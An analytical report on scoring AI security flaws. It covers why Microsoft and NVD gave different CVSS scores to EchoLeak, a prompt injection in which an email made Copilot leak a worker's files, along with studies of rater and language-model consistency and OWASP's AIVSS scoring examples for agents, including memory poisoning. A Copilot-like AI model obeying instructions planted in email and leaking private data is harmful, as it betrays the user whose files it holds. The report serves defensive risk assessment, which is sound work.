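| | Integrity none | Integrity low |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the gap and integrity for 0.7, whichever rating changes first. Before rounding, though, scope adds 1.03 points if integrity is none and 1.19 if it is low, while integrity adds 0.62 or 0.78 depending on scope. Either way, scope accounts for roughly three-fifths of the gap. Neither change alone raises the score to 9.0, where the critical level starts.

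Most of the effect of scope comes from the 8% multiplier. Changing only the scope in NVD's ratings adds 0.40 points through the different impact formula and 0.63 through the multiplier. About half of that 0.63 comes from applying the multiplier to the exploitability part, which Microsoft and NVD rated identically.

The weights have a better basis than numbering low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, even though they look arbitrary. The group of specialists that maintains CVSS for FIRST rated real vulnerabilities and sorted them into severity levels, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. The group accepted deviations of up to 0.5. In FIRST's example, a combination meant to be high may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Microsoft's score is at the top of that range, so the "critical" label could be a side effect of how the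 formula was adjusted. The specialists may also have intended that label, but FIRST doesn't list the intended level for each combination.

### Did the attack cross a boundary?

Microsoft has a reasonable case for rating scope as changed. The flaw was in Copilot, but the stolen data was in mailboxes, file stores and chats that have their own access rules. FIRST treats a database as part of an application's scope if only that application uses it, but people also use these services without Copilot.

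The case for NVD's rating is that Copilot already had legitimate access to the worker's files. If the same Microsoft 365 permissions govern both the assistant and the files, one authority manages both and scope is unchanged. FIRST's guidance for CVSS 4.0 applies similar reasoning to SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web form. If the web application and its database share credentials, the attack normally stays within one security scope.

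The researchers describe the boundary differently, objecting in TechRepublic's report that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. By this account, the attack crossed a boundary between two pieces of text in the same model's input, one from a stranger and one from the worker's files. CVSS 3.1 defines scope by components and the authorities that manage them, so it has no rating for a boundary inside a model's input. An assessor has to choose the closest conventional boundary, and both choices are defensible.

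Microsoft doesn't seem to score every Copilot flaw the same way. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later disclosure flaw with the same ratings as EchoLeak and a score of 9.3, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists another with scope unchanged and a score of 7.5. The flaws may differ in ways that justify the different scores, but the short public descriptions don't include an explanation.

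### Is obeying the attacker a loss of integrity?

EchoLeak made Copilot follow instructions from someone who had no right to give them. If integrity covers behaviour as well as data, this unauthorised change in Copilot's behaviour is an integrity violation. Vassilev's definition, which counts incorrect model output as an integrity violation, supports this conclusion.

CVSS defines integrity more narrowly. FIRST describes it as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and its rating level depends on how much data an attacker can modify and how serious the consequences are. CVSS applies confidentiality and integrity to the data a component uses, and availability to the component itself. On this reading, an email that makes Copilot reveal a contract without altering it has no integrity impact, which matches NVD's rating.

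There are still two arguments for a higher rating within CVSS's own terms. Copilot's answers are information too, so if a stranger's email can determine what they contain, the worker can't trust them even though every file is intact. FIRST also counts repudiation as an integrity impact in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the user guide to the newer version. Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something, or that nobody can establish who did it. One of FIRST's examples is an attacker who gains no new powers but acts as another user with the same privileges. If a hijacked assistant searches a worker's files and the logs show only that the worker's assistant searched them, the case is similar. (That guidance is for version 4.0, so it doesn't bind an assessor using 3.1.)

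The counterargument is that the change in behaviour is only the means of getting the information out. FIRST tells assessors to rate the final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. SQL injection also makes a system run commands its owner never approved, but if those commands can only read data, the outcome is a loss of confidentiality. Scoring the change in behaviour as well would count the same loss twice.

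It would also make the integrity rating less useful. Every successful prompt injection would get at least a low rating, including one against an assistant that can only read data. A security team looking for agents that an attacker could use to alter a payroll file would find the same low rating on systems that can't alter anything.

A better convention for CVSS is to rate what the attacker can change by controlling the assistant. If the attacker can only extract text, the integrity impact is none. If the attacker can make the assistant show a false bank account number to someone about to pay an invoice, the impact is at least low and perhaps high. For an agent that can edit the payroll, it is high. Under this convention, NVD's rating fits the public description of EchoLeak, which mentions only disclosure. But Microsoft knows the system far better and may have had evidence that the attacker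 could also alter Copilot's answers. Neither record gives reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

STAR Labs' entry for CVE-2025-53787 gives two different integrity ratings. Its vector string rates integrity as none, with a base score of 7.5, but its table of ratings lists integrity as low. The entry also gives a score of 7.1 after adjusting for exploit code and the available fix, which the formula produces only if integrity is low. With integrity at none, the adjusted score would be 6.5.

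FIRST's guide also limits how far an assessor should follow an attack's consequences. In its example, a web server leaks its administrator's password to a remote attacker. The assessor should count only the loss of confidentiality, because nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a place to log in. (The example's vector string puts the high rating under availability, evidently by mistake.) Under the same rule, if a leaked Copilot chat contained a password to the payroll system, later tampering with that system would not count toward EchoLeak's integrity rating.

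### Adjusting the score to the organisation

Both published figures are base scores, which rate a vulnerability's severity independently of any particular organisation. FIRST recommends adjusting them for current conditions and for the environment where the system runs.

Microsoft's full vector string includes ratings for current conditions: unproven exploit code (0.91), an available official fix (0.95) and a confirmed report (1). Multiplying 9.3 by these gives 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1, so the flaw is rated high instead of critical. The same adjustments reduce NVD's 7.5 to 6.5, which is medium.

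An organisation can also rate how much confidentiality matters to it. A high requirement multiplies the confidentiality weight by 1.5, and a low one halves it. If a law firm starts from NVD's ratings and sets the requirement to high, the confidentiality weight becomes 0.84, the impact part becomes 6.42 × 0.84 = 5.393, and the total is 9.280. This rounds up to 9.3, the same as Microsoft's score, with no change to scope or integrity. A company that uses Copilot only on published brochures could set the requirement to low and get 5.7.

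The scores for these two customers differ by 3.6 points, twice the gap between Microsoft's and NVD's scores. When a team decides what to fix first, the sensitivity of its own data can matter more than which official score is right.

Many teams never make these adjustments and import a score from a database, so the score they get depends on which database they use. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only 9.3, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists only NVD's 7.5. A company that requires staff to deal with critical flaws within a week and high ones within a month would give them a week for EchoLeak if it used the first score and a month if it used the second. In this case the difference had no practical effect, because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

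### What CVSS 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 removes scope. Instead, an assessor rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and again for any subsequent systems, which are other systems that the attack harms. If a flaw in a web application lets an attacker interfere with visitors' browsers, the browsers are subsequent systems. If the flaw only crashes the web server, the visitors' inconvenience doesn't count as a separate impact.

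An assessor who treats Copilot and the mailbox as one system would record EchoLeak's high confidentiality loss under the vulnerable system, while one who treats them as separate would record at least part of it under subsequent systems. They would still disagree, but a reader could see where each located the harm, which a single "scope changed" rating does not show. The question about integrity remains, because the guide still ties integrity to data. INCIBE's page listed EchoLeak's version 4.0 score as pending.

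FIRST also replaced the way it derives the numbers. Version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations of ratings but only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1. The specialists could not rank millions of combinations by hand, so they proceeded in stages:

1. They grouped the combinations into 270 sets with broadly similar ratings.
2. Experts compared sets with each other and chose the more severe one each time.
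3. The Elo algorithm, which ranks chess players from the results of their games, turned these choices into points and put the 270 sets in order.
4. Five members of the group, which has more than 30, marked where they thought low, medium, high and critical should begin and end. FIRST averaged their answers.
5. A clustering method fitted the sets in each level into the scores available there, for instance 9.0 to 10.0 for critical, keeping sets with similar points together.
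6. A small adjustment within each set ensures that changing any rating moves the score by at least 0.1.

The result is a lookup table with small corrections. According to CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre, an assessor's ratings place a flaw in six categories, which together determine its position in the table. OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, builds on this version.

This method is easier to justify than a formula with a 15th power in it, because experts can judge which of two vulnerabilities is worse without having to say how many times worse it is. But Elo points measure how consistently experts rate one vulnerability as worse than another, not how much harm either one does. Every expert would agree that losing $101 is worse than losing $100, so the two losses could be far apart in points despite being nearly equal in dollars. A score of 8 in version 4.0 therefore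 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 4. The line between high and critical, on which many repair deadlines depend, is also based on the opinions of five volunteers.

### NVD no longer adds a second score as routine

NVD used to score every vulnerability it received, even if the submitter had already scored it. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would no longer routinely add a separate score in such cases, though users can still request one.

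The reason was a rise in submissions, which grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. They now prioritise flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in certain critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. They mark other new entries "Not Scheduled". In August NIST asked for public comments on modernising the database for AI-powered vulnerability research, according to Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026).

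If Microsoft published EchoLeak today, its 9.3 would probably be the only official CVSS score. Relying on the vendor has some merit, because the vendor knows whether its assistant and its mail system share an access authority. But vendors also have a reason to make their own flaws look minor, although Microsoft gave the higher score here. One case can't show how often assessors disagree, but NVD's second vector string revealed that EchoLeak's severity depended on two debatable ratings. A team that sees only the vendor's score can still read the vector string, change the ratings it doubts and recalculate.

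## Do raters agree? Studies of human and machine scoring

Microsoft and NVD disagreed on two of EchoLeak's eight ratings. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested how consistently people apply CVSS by asking 196 of its users to score the same vulnerabilities.

The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, and half of them considered themselves advanced or expert. Each scored four of eight flaws under version 3.1, using short written descriptions. Six of the eight flaws were ordinary vulnerabilities. The other two were weaknesses that help an attacker but do no damage on their own, such as a web server that reveals its version number.

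The researchers concentrated on attack vector, user interaction and scope because experienced users had told them that these ratings cause arguments. The results therefore show how much people disagree about difficult ratings on common flaws, not average disagreement. An earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, summarised by Wunder and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the average because it drew most of its vulnerabilities at random. Its 384 participants used CVSS version 2, and 38% of their evaluations differed from NVD's in severity level.

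Wunder and colleagues didn't analyse agreement on confidentiality, integrity and availability, because those ratings depend heavily on what a system does and what data it holds. Participants complained about missing context 67 times for these ratings, compared with nine times for scope. Participants were also asked what the availability rating covers, and only 38% chose the correct answer. FIRST's guide limits it to the performance and operation of the component, but 57% included the availability of data. If an attacker deletes a payroll file and the payroll software keeps running, many raters would apparently record a loss of availability that doesn't count under CVSS.

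### Disagreement by rating

The researchers determined the correct answers in this table themselves, based on similar cases in FIRST's published examples. Finn's coefficient measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random answers would give.

| Rating | Vulnerability | Participants' answers | Correct answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Google Chrome flaw | 70% network, 30% local | Network | 0.33 |
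| Attack vector | Adobe Acrobat flaw | 60% local, 40% network | Local | 0.21 |
| Attack vector | Interception of an app's traffic | 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent network | Network | 0.75 |
| User interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% required | Required | 0.25 |
| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% required | Required | 0.02 |
| Scope | Both cross-site scripting flaws | About 60% unchanged | Changed | 0.04 |
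| Scope | SQL injection, Chrome, Acrobat | About 60% unchanged | Unchanged | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Cross-site scripting is an attack that makes a website run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected version, the victim has to click a specially made link. In the stored version, the code is saved on the page and runs for everyone who opens it. FIRST counts opening the page as user interaction, but about four in ten participants did not count it.

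The scope results are worse. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws, whether the correct answer was changed or unchanged, so their answers hardly depended on the vulnerability. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Scope also accounted for most of the gap between EchoLeak's two scores.

A majority vote on scope would have been right for three flaws and wrong for two. Raters are consistent if they give the same answer, and correct if that answer matches some standard. If all 196 participants had rated scope as unchanged for stored cross-site scripting, they would have agreed perfectly and all been wrong. A program that calculates scores from fixed rules can also be consistently wrong.

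### How Finn's coefficient works

Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the raters' answers with the spread that random answers would produce. Suppose 100 people rate attack vector as physical (1), local (2), adjacent network (3) or network (4). Seventy choose network and 30 choose local.

1. The average answer is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.
2. The variance, which is the average squared distance from 3.4, is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.84.
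3. If people answered at random, a quarter would choose each value and the variance would be 1.25.
4. The coefficient is 1 − 0.84 / 1.25 = 0.33, the same as for the Chrome flaw.

If the 30 dissenters choose adjacent network instead of local, the split is still 70 to 30, but the variance falls to 0.21 and the coefficient rises to 0.83. Wunder and colleagues use this effect to explain why the traffic interception flaw got such a high coefficient even though its raters were split about as badly as those for the other flaws. Finn's coefficient assumes equally spaced values, but attack vector is an ordinal scale.

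The assumption is a poor fit for CVSS, which weights network at 0.85, adjacent network at 0.62 and local at 0.55. If NVD had rated EchoLeak's attack vector as adjacent network, its score would have been 6.5 instead of 7.5, and if NVD had rated it as local, 6.2. The two mistakes have similar effects on the score, but Finn's coefficient counts the second as twice as large as the first. A team that measures its own agreement should look at the percentages as well as the coefficient.

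### Rating the same flaw again

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws from the first round, mixed with two that were new to them. The descriptions were the same, but 68% of the participants gave a different severity level.

That figure counts people, each of whom had two chances to change a rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) had a different severity level. Severity rose in 27 and fell in 24, so the participants hadn't become generally stricter or more lenient, and the changes look more like noise. The choice of flaws also made disagreement more likely. Two of the four were the weaknesses that do no damage alone, and the researchers chose the other two because people had rated them less consistently the first time.

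The least stable rating was for a missing protection setting for browser cookies, which 15 of 27 people moved to another level. In the main survey, one participant admitted to arbitrarily picking "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score for one of these weaknesses, although a vector string is supposed to give the reasons for a score.

### Does expertise help?

In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), Allodi and colleagues compared computer science students, security students and security professionals. All three groups attended the same introductory CVSS seminar and could consult a summary of the definitions. According to Wunder and colleagues, the computer science students matched NVD's ratings less often than the other two groups, and accuracy rose with years of work experience. But the security students and professionals also produced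 a broad range of scores.

Wunder and colleagues found no effect of years spent using CVSS on how many ratings people got right. All the personal factors they examined, including experience, training and attitudes, together explained only 12% of the variation in that number.

These findings are compatible if knowledge helps beginners but makes little difference after that. Everyone in the later study already used CVSS, while the earlier one included students with no security background. The earlier study also left out scope, because even CVSS's designers disagree about how to rate it. Hiring a more senior assessor is therefore unlikely to settle a dispute like the one over EchoLeak's scope.

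### Different systems, same vulnerabilities

Scores can also differ because people use different systems. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares four of them on the same vulnerabilities:

- CVSS, which rates severity
- EPSS, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability
- Microsoft's Exploitability Index, which rates how likely exploitation is
- SSVC, a decision tree that ends in an action, such as "immediate" or "defer"

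*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compared four scoring systems on 600 vulnerabilities from Microsoft's monthly updates between April and July 2024. It reports that EPSS flagged very few vulnerabilities, while the other three systems put too many in their high-priority categories. The systems disagreed even about flaws of the same technical type.

Attackers had exploited 13 of the vulnerabilities. Of these, 12 had CVSS scores above 7 out of 10, but most had low EPSS scores. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* argues that all 13 should have had CVSS scores above 9 because attackers were using them, but this reasoning confuses severity with likelihood.

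The low EPSS scores are a more serious problem, because EPSS is meant to predict exploitation. In a separate check of exploited vulnerabilities, 275 (22%) had no EPSS score before the exploitation became known.

These differences come from the scoring systems rather than the raters. Two assessors who agree on every fact about a vulnerability will still rank it differently if one uses CVSS and the other uses EPSS. A team that combines scores from several systems in one list has to check that the systems measure the same thing.

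### Scoring 56 attacks on language models

The studies so far concern ordinary software. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) made an early attempt to test scoring systems on AI. They scored 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, using CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's Risk Rating and DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.

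Three AI models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, scored the attacks. The researchers averaged the three answers for each factor, rounded to the nearest level and reviewed the models' reasoning. They concluded that existing scoring systems are inadequate for such attacks because the scores vary too little.

For numerical scores, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. OWASP's Risk Rating scores each loss on a scale of about ten points. The table gives the average score for each attack type, with the published coefficient in brackets.

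| Attack type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak (the attacker has the model's weights) | 4.6 (10%) | 6.6 (7%) | 2.0 (56%) |
| Black-box jailbreak (the attacker can only send prompts) | 8.0 (8%) | 1.6 (56%) | 1.0 (0%) |
| Prompt injection | 4.8 (24%) | 7.9 (8%) | 2.6 (34%) |
| Evasion | 1.3 (50%) | 8.0 (9%) | 0.8 (83%) |
| Extraction | 8.3 (6%) | 1.3 (50%) | 1.3 (50%) |
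| Inference | 8.0 (6%) | 1.3 (50%) | 2.0 (0%) |
| Poisoning | 6.5 (8%) | 8.0 (6%) | 3.8 (13%) |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its refusal rules. "Extraction" here mostly means recovering training data, whereas in Microsoft's starter table it means copying the model.

CVSS ratings are words, so the researchers measured their variation by entropy. Entropy is 0 if all eight attacks of a type get the same rating, and 1 if they split evenly between two ratings. Every poisoning attack was rated low for confidentiality, high for integrity and none for availability, so the entropy was 0 for all three. The final ratings were also identical within white-box jailbreaks, evasion, extraction and inference, which gives each type an entropy of 0 on all three. Black-box jailbreaks are an exception, with integrity rated high for three attacks, low for three and none for two, which gives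 an entropy of 1.56.

### Does low variation mean poor scoring?

The first of several reasons to doubt the conclusion is that the researchers measured variation within each type, and attacks of one type usually have the same goal. All eight extraction attacks are meant to get confidential data out of a model, so their confidentiality ratings should be similar. The Risk Rating scores vary a lot between types, with the seven averages having a coefficient of variation of about 40% for confidentiality and 60% for integrity. The system easily separates evasion from extraction, which is often what a security team needs.

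The coefficient is also misleading when the average is close to zero. Every extraction attack scored 8 or 9 for confidentiality and 1 or 2 for integrity. The scores differ by at most one point in both cases, but the published coefficients are 6% and 50%. Mansour Bahar and Wazan credit the Risk Rating with somewhat more variability than CVSS on these three factors, and part of that comes from dividing by small numbers. (Some of the published coefficients are wrong too. The eight integrity scores for extraction give 35%, not 50%.)

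Averaging also hides disagreement. For all eight white-box jailbreaks, GPT-4o rated the CVSS confidentiality impact high, while Llama and Perplexity both rated it none. The rounded average, low, became the final rating for all eight, although none of the models had given it. The entropy is therefore 0, which looks like perfect uniformity even though the models disagreed on every attack.

The final scores don't show how much the models disagreed. For the first poisoning attack, GPT-4o's ratings gave 7.7 (high), Llama's gave 10 (critical) and Perplexity's gave 5.9 (medium), while the final score was 7.5. The paper's appendix also contains scoring errors. Five sets of Llama's ratings are identical to Microsoft's for EchoLeak, and the appendix scores each of them 8.2, though the formula gives 9.3.

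The method's validation is weak too. The researchers tested it on nine vulnerabilities published between 2014 and 2019 that already had public scores. The models matched 26 of the 27 ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and 97% of all the CVSS ratings, but only 75% of the SSVC ratings for the same vulnerabilities. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. Another explanation is that the models had seen the CVSS scores, which many websites reproduce, but far fewer SSVC ratings. Nine cases are too few to show which explanation is right. But most of the 56 attacks had no such scores, so success on the old vulnerabilities is weak evidence that the models scored the attacks accurately.

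The study still supports the narrower claim that CVSS, with three levels for each impact, often can't rank two attacks of the same type by impact. Showing that this is a failure would require attacks of one type that are known to do different amounts of harm, and the study has no independent measure of harm.

### How accurate are language models as raters?

A year later, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *From Description to Score*. They gave six language models the descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities, asked for all eight CVSS ratings, and compared the answers with the ratings in the public CVE list. The bottom row shows how often a rater would be right by always choosing the most common rating.

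| Model | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 78% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 70% | 62% |
| Grok 3 | 65% | 68% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 57% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 | 56% | 56% | 51% |
| Most common rating | 45% | 37% | 40% |

The models clearly use information in the descriptions, but even GPT-5 got all three impact ratings right for at most 68% of the vulnerabilities. It did worse relative to guessing on some other ratings. For attack complexity, it was right 84.7% of the time, while always answering "low" would have been right 83.9%.

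The researchers withheld each vulnerability's CVE number. When they included it in a trial on 1,000 vulnerabilities, accuracy rose sharply because the models used the number to recall the published ratings. GPT-4o, one of the three raters in the earlier validation, scored only 62% to 70% here, which makes that validation's 26 out of 27 look even more doubtful. Newer models may do better, but they can't infer facts that a description leaves out.

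Agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right. All six got the availability rating wrong for the same 28.7% of vulnerabilities. A team that trusts a rating because several models agree on it would miss many of these errors.

Calling a model's rating wrong also needs some care, because people assigned the ratings in the CVE list. A model that rated EchoLeak's integrity impact as none would be wrong by Microsoft's rating and right by NVD's. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of language models that score reports from bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for finding flaws), uses the ratings agreed when staff reviewed each report. But one report doesn't state who calls the vulnerable function, so the attack vector can be read in two ways. The reviewers chose one reading and some of the models' ratings matched the other, so accuracy in this case measures whether a model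 made the same assumption as the reviewers.

That study also records the size and direction of each error, which simple accuracy does not measure. If a flaw is critical, rating it "high" and rating it "low" are both errors, but only the "low" rating is likely to leave it unfixed for months. *Narratives Mislead* classes any error of two or more severity levels as high-risk.

### What reduces disagreement?

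Written definitions are the usual remedy for disagreement between raters, and Talbot recommends them for risk matrices. CVSS has had them for years, but 30% of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' study had never read the documentation. Those who consulted it while scoring did about 0.4 standard deviations better. This is a correlation, so it may only show that careful people both read the guide and score well. Participants who had taken FIRST's training courses did no better than the rest, but there were so few of them that the study could easily have missed an effect.

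Adding information to the descriptions has mixed results. In *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018), 67 students scored vulnerabilities described in different amounts of detail. Extra information sometimes helped them, but its wording sometimes misled them. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that language models were no more accurate when descriptions were longer or when the product's name and the type of weakness were added in a standard format. They still think descriptions need more context, such as the privileges an attacker requires. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it yet.

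They compared prompts with zero, two, five and ten worked examples on 6,000 vulnerabilities, and two examples gave the best results. This finding is for language models and may not apply to people.

Combining the models' ratings helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained another program to predict the correct rating from all six models' answers. Its average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5 alone. Accuracy improved most for scope, by about three percentage points, and by less than one point for each of the three impact ratings. The program can correct little if the models make the same mistakes.

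The equivalent for human raters is independent double scoring, in which two people score a flaw without seeing each other's answers. More than half of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' study said that coworkers always or often reviewed their scores. But a reviewer who sees the first score isn't independent, and the study didn't measure whether review helped.

If 60% of raters would call a flaw's scope unchanged, two independent raters will disagree 48% of the time, so double scoring would reveal the disagreement in about half of cases. Majority voting is less useful because it only raises the chance of an "unchanged" score from 60% with one rater to 65% with three. "Unchanged" was the wrong answer for the cross-site scripting flaws, so voting would make that error more likely.

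A second score is therefore more useful for finding disagreements than for averaging. If one assessor rates the recruitment agent's integrity impact high and the other rates it none, recording it as low would repeat the mistake with the jailbreaks. The assessors should find out whether they disagree about what the agent can do or what integrity means. They can settle the first by checking the agent's permissions, and the second by writing down a convention and rescoring the other agents to match.

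## OWASP's AIVSS formula for AI agents

An agent's permissions affect how much damage a flaw can do, but CVSS has no separate rating for them. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, rates permissions and nine other properties of the agent, and combines these ratings with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score.

OWASP released version 0.8 of AIVSS on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It had expected to publish version 1.0 during the year (*OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*, 2025). But 0.8 was still the current version in July (Westcott, 2026, *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*), and no later one seems to have followed.

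OWASP adds the extra ratings because an agent's abilities can amplify an ordinary flaw. In its example, a reporting tool has an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is high. OWASP considers the same flaw critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

### The ten factors

An assessor rates each factor 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
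|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within strict limits | Broad, powerful access, for instance to cloud accounts |
| Language | Only structured inputs control the agent | Natural language for searches and questions | Natural language drives plans and tool use |
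| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | Wide variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Complete, traceable logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
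| Identity | One fixed account | A few limited changes of role | Takes on roles freely or crosses between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The factors don't distinguish between confidentiality, integrity and availability. The ratings for those three affect the AIVSS result only through the CVSS score, so a reader who wants to know what an attacker could steal, alter or shut down still needs the CVSS vector string.

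### The formula

The ten ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10, which goes into this formula:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum/10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The part in brackets adds some of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 to the CVSS score. CVSS 3.1 combines losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability in a similar way. For the SQL injection flaw, the gap is 2, and a factor sum of 5 is enough to raise the score from 8.0 to 9.0, which is rated critical.

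The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default, arguing that attackers can quickly turn a demonstration into an attack because many exploits against agents are plain text. The multiplier applies only to the amount added for the agent, so a theoretical flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 still gets at least 9.4 before mitigation.

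The mitigation factor is 1 if the organisation has no effective controls, and lower if it has some.

### Scoring a poisoned memory

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the document store that a public relations agent searches before it writes anything. The agent then leaks internal company data. OWASP rates the integrity loss high and the other two losses low, for a CVSS score of 5.8. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

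1. The gap is 10 − 5.8 = 4.2.
2. Autonomy, language, context, opacity, persistence and self-modification get 1. Tools, non-determinism and multi-agent get 0.5, and identity gets 0. The factor sum is 7.5.
3. The amount added for the agent is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.0555.
4. The total is 8.8555. With a mitigation factor of 1, it rounds to 8.9, which is high.

Each half-step on a factor changes the score by 4.2 × 0.05 × 0.97, or about 0.20 points. OWASP gives non-determinism 0.5 because the agent varies somewhat in how it uses the documents it finds. An assessor who thought the agent's guardrails were weak would give non-determinism 1, and the overall score would be 9.1, which is critical.

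The threat multiplier can also push the score over the threshold. If attackers have already used the flaw, the total is exactly 8.95, which rounds up to 9.0. Setting "partial" to 0.6 instead of 0.5 has the same effect, even though the assessors' judgements stay the same.

Other disagreements lower the score. OWASP rates self-modification 1 because, it says, the agent changes its own knowledge by retrieving documents. But the employee, not the agent, changed the documents, and under the rubric a 1 is only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. With self-modification at 0, the score is 8.4.

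No study seems to have measured how often assessors agree on AIVSS ratings. CVSS users split roughly 60 to 40 on scope, so AIVSS assessors may disagree too.

### Rating the agent or the attack

Although the rubric describes the agent, OWASP often rates the attack. In its example of untraceability, the logs of several agents running in parallel are missing or incorrect. OWASP scores both language and context 0 because the fault is a coding error unrelated to either.

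But these agents may well take instructions in natural language and use a wide range of signals, as the agents in most of the other examples do. If so, both factors score 1 under the rubric, which raises the factor sum from 6.5 to 8.5 and the overall score from 8.3 (high) to 9.2 (critical). A team should decide which reading it will use before scoring.

In another example, an attacker uses a faked identity to extort money from a chief executive. OWASP appears to rate the attacker's own agent and gives it 1 for autonomy because the deepfake runs the conversation alone. The executive's company can't reduce that score by redesigning its systems.

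OWASP also counts some facts twice. In its tool misuse example, an agent has access to internal development tools. OWASP rates the CVSS impact on other systems high because of this access, then scores the tools and multi-agent factors 1 each for much the same reason. Setting both factors to 0 lowers the score only from 9.9 to 9.8 here, because the CVSS score of 9.4 leaves at most 0.6 points to add.

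### Why most scores end up near 10

All ten examples use a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (critical) | 9.0 | 9.9 (critical) |
| Access control violation | 8.7 (high) | 8.0 | 9.7 (critical) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 (high) | 8.0 | 9.4 (critical) |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 (critical) | 9.5 | 10.0 (critical) |
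| Identity impersonation | 7.4 (high) | 7.5 | 9.3 (critical) |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 (medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (high) |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 (medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (critical) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 (critical) | 6.5 | 9.7 (critical) |
| Untraceability | 5.3 (medium) | 6.5 | 8.3 (high) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (high) |

The first eight examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4 but AIVSS scores from only 8.9 to 10.0, and AIVSS rates seven of them critical. Across all ten examples, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0. CVSS puts the ten in four severity levels (three critical, three high, three medium and one low), while AIVSS puts them in two.

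Before rounding, the extra ratings change the order of only one of the 45 possible pairs of risks, moving cascading failures ahead of identity impersonation. They remove most of the differences in severity level and add almost nothing to the ranking. OWASP says AIVSS can significantly reorder findings, and it could for agents that differ more from each other, but the factor sums in OWASP's own examples are all between 6.5 and 9.5.

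The compression follows from the formula. Let *k* be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Without mitigation,

AIVSS = 10*k* + (1 − *k*) × CVSS

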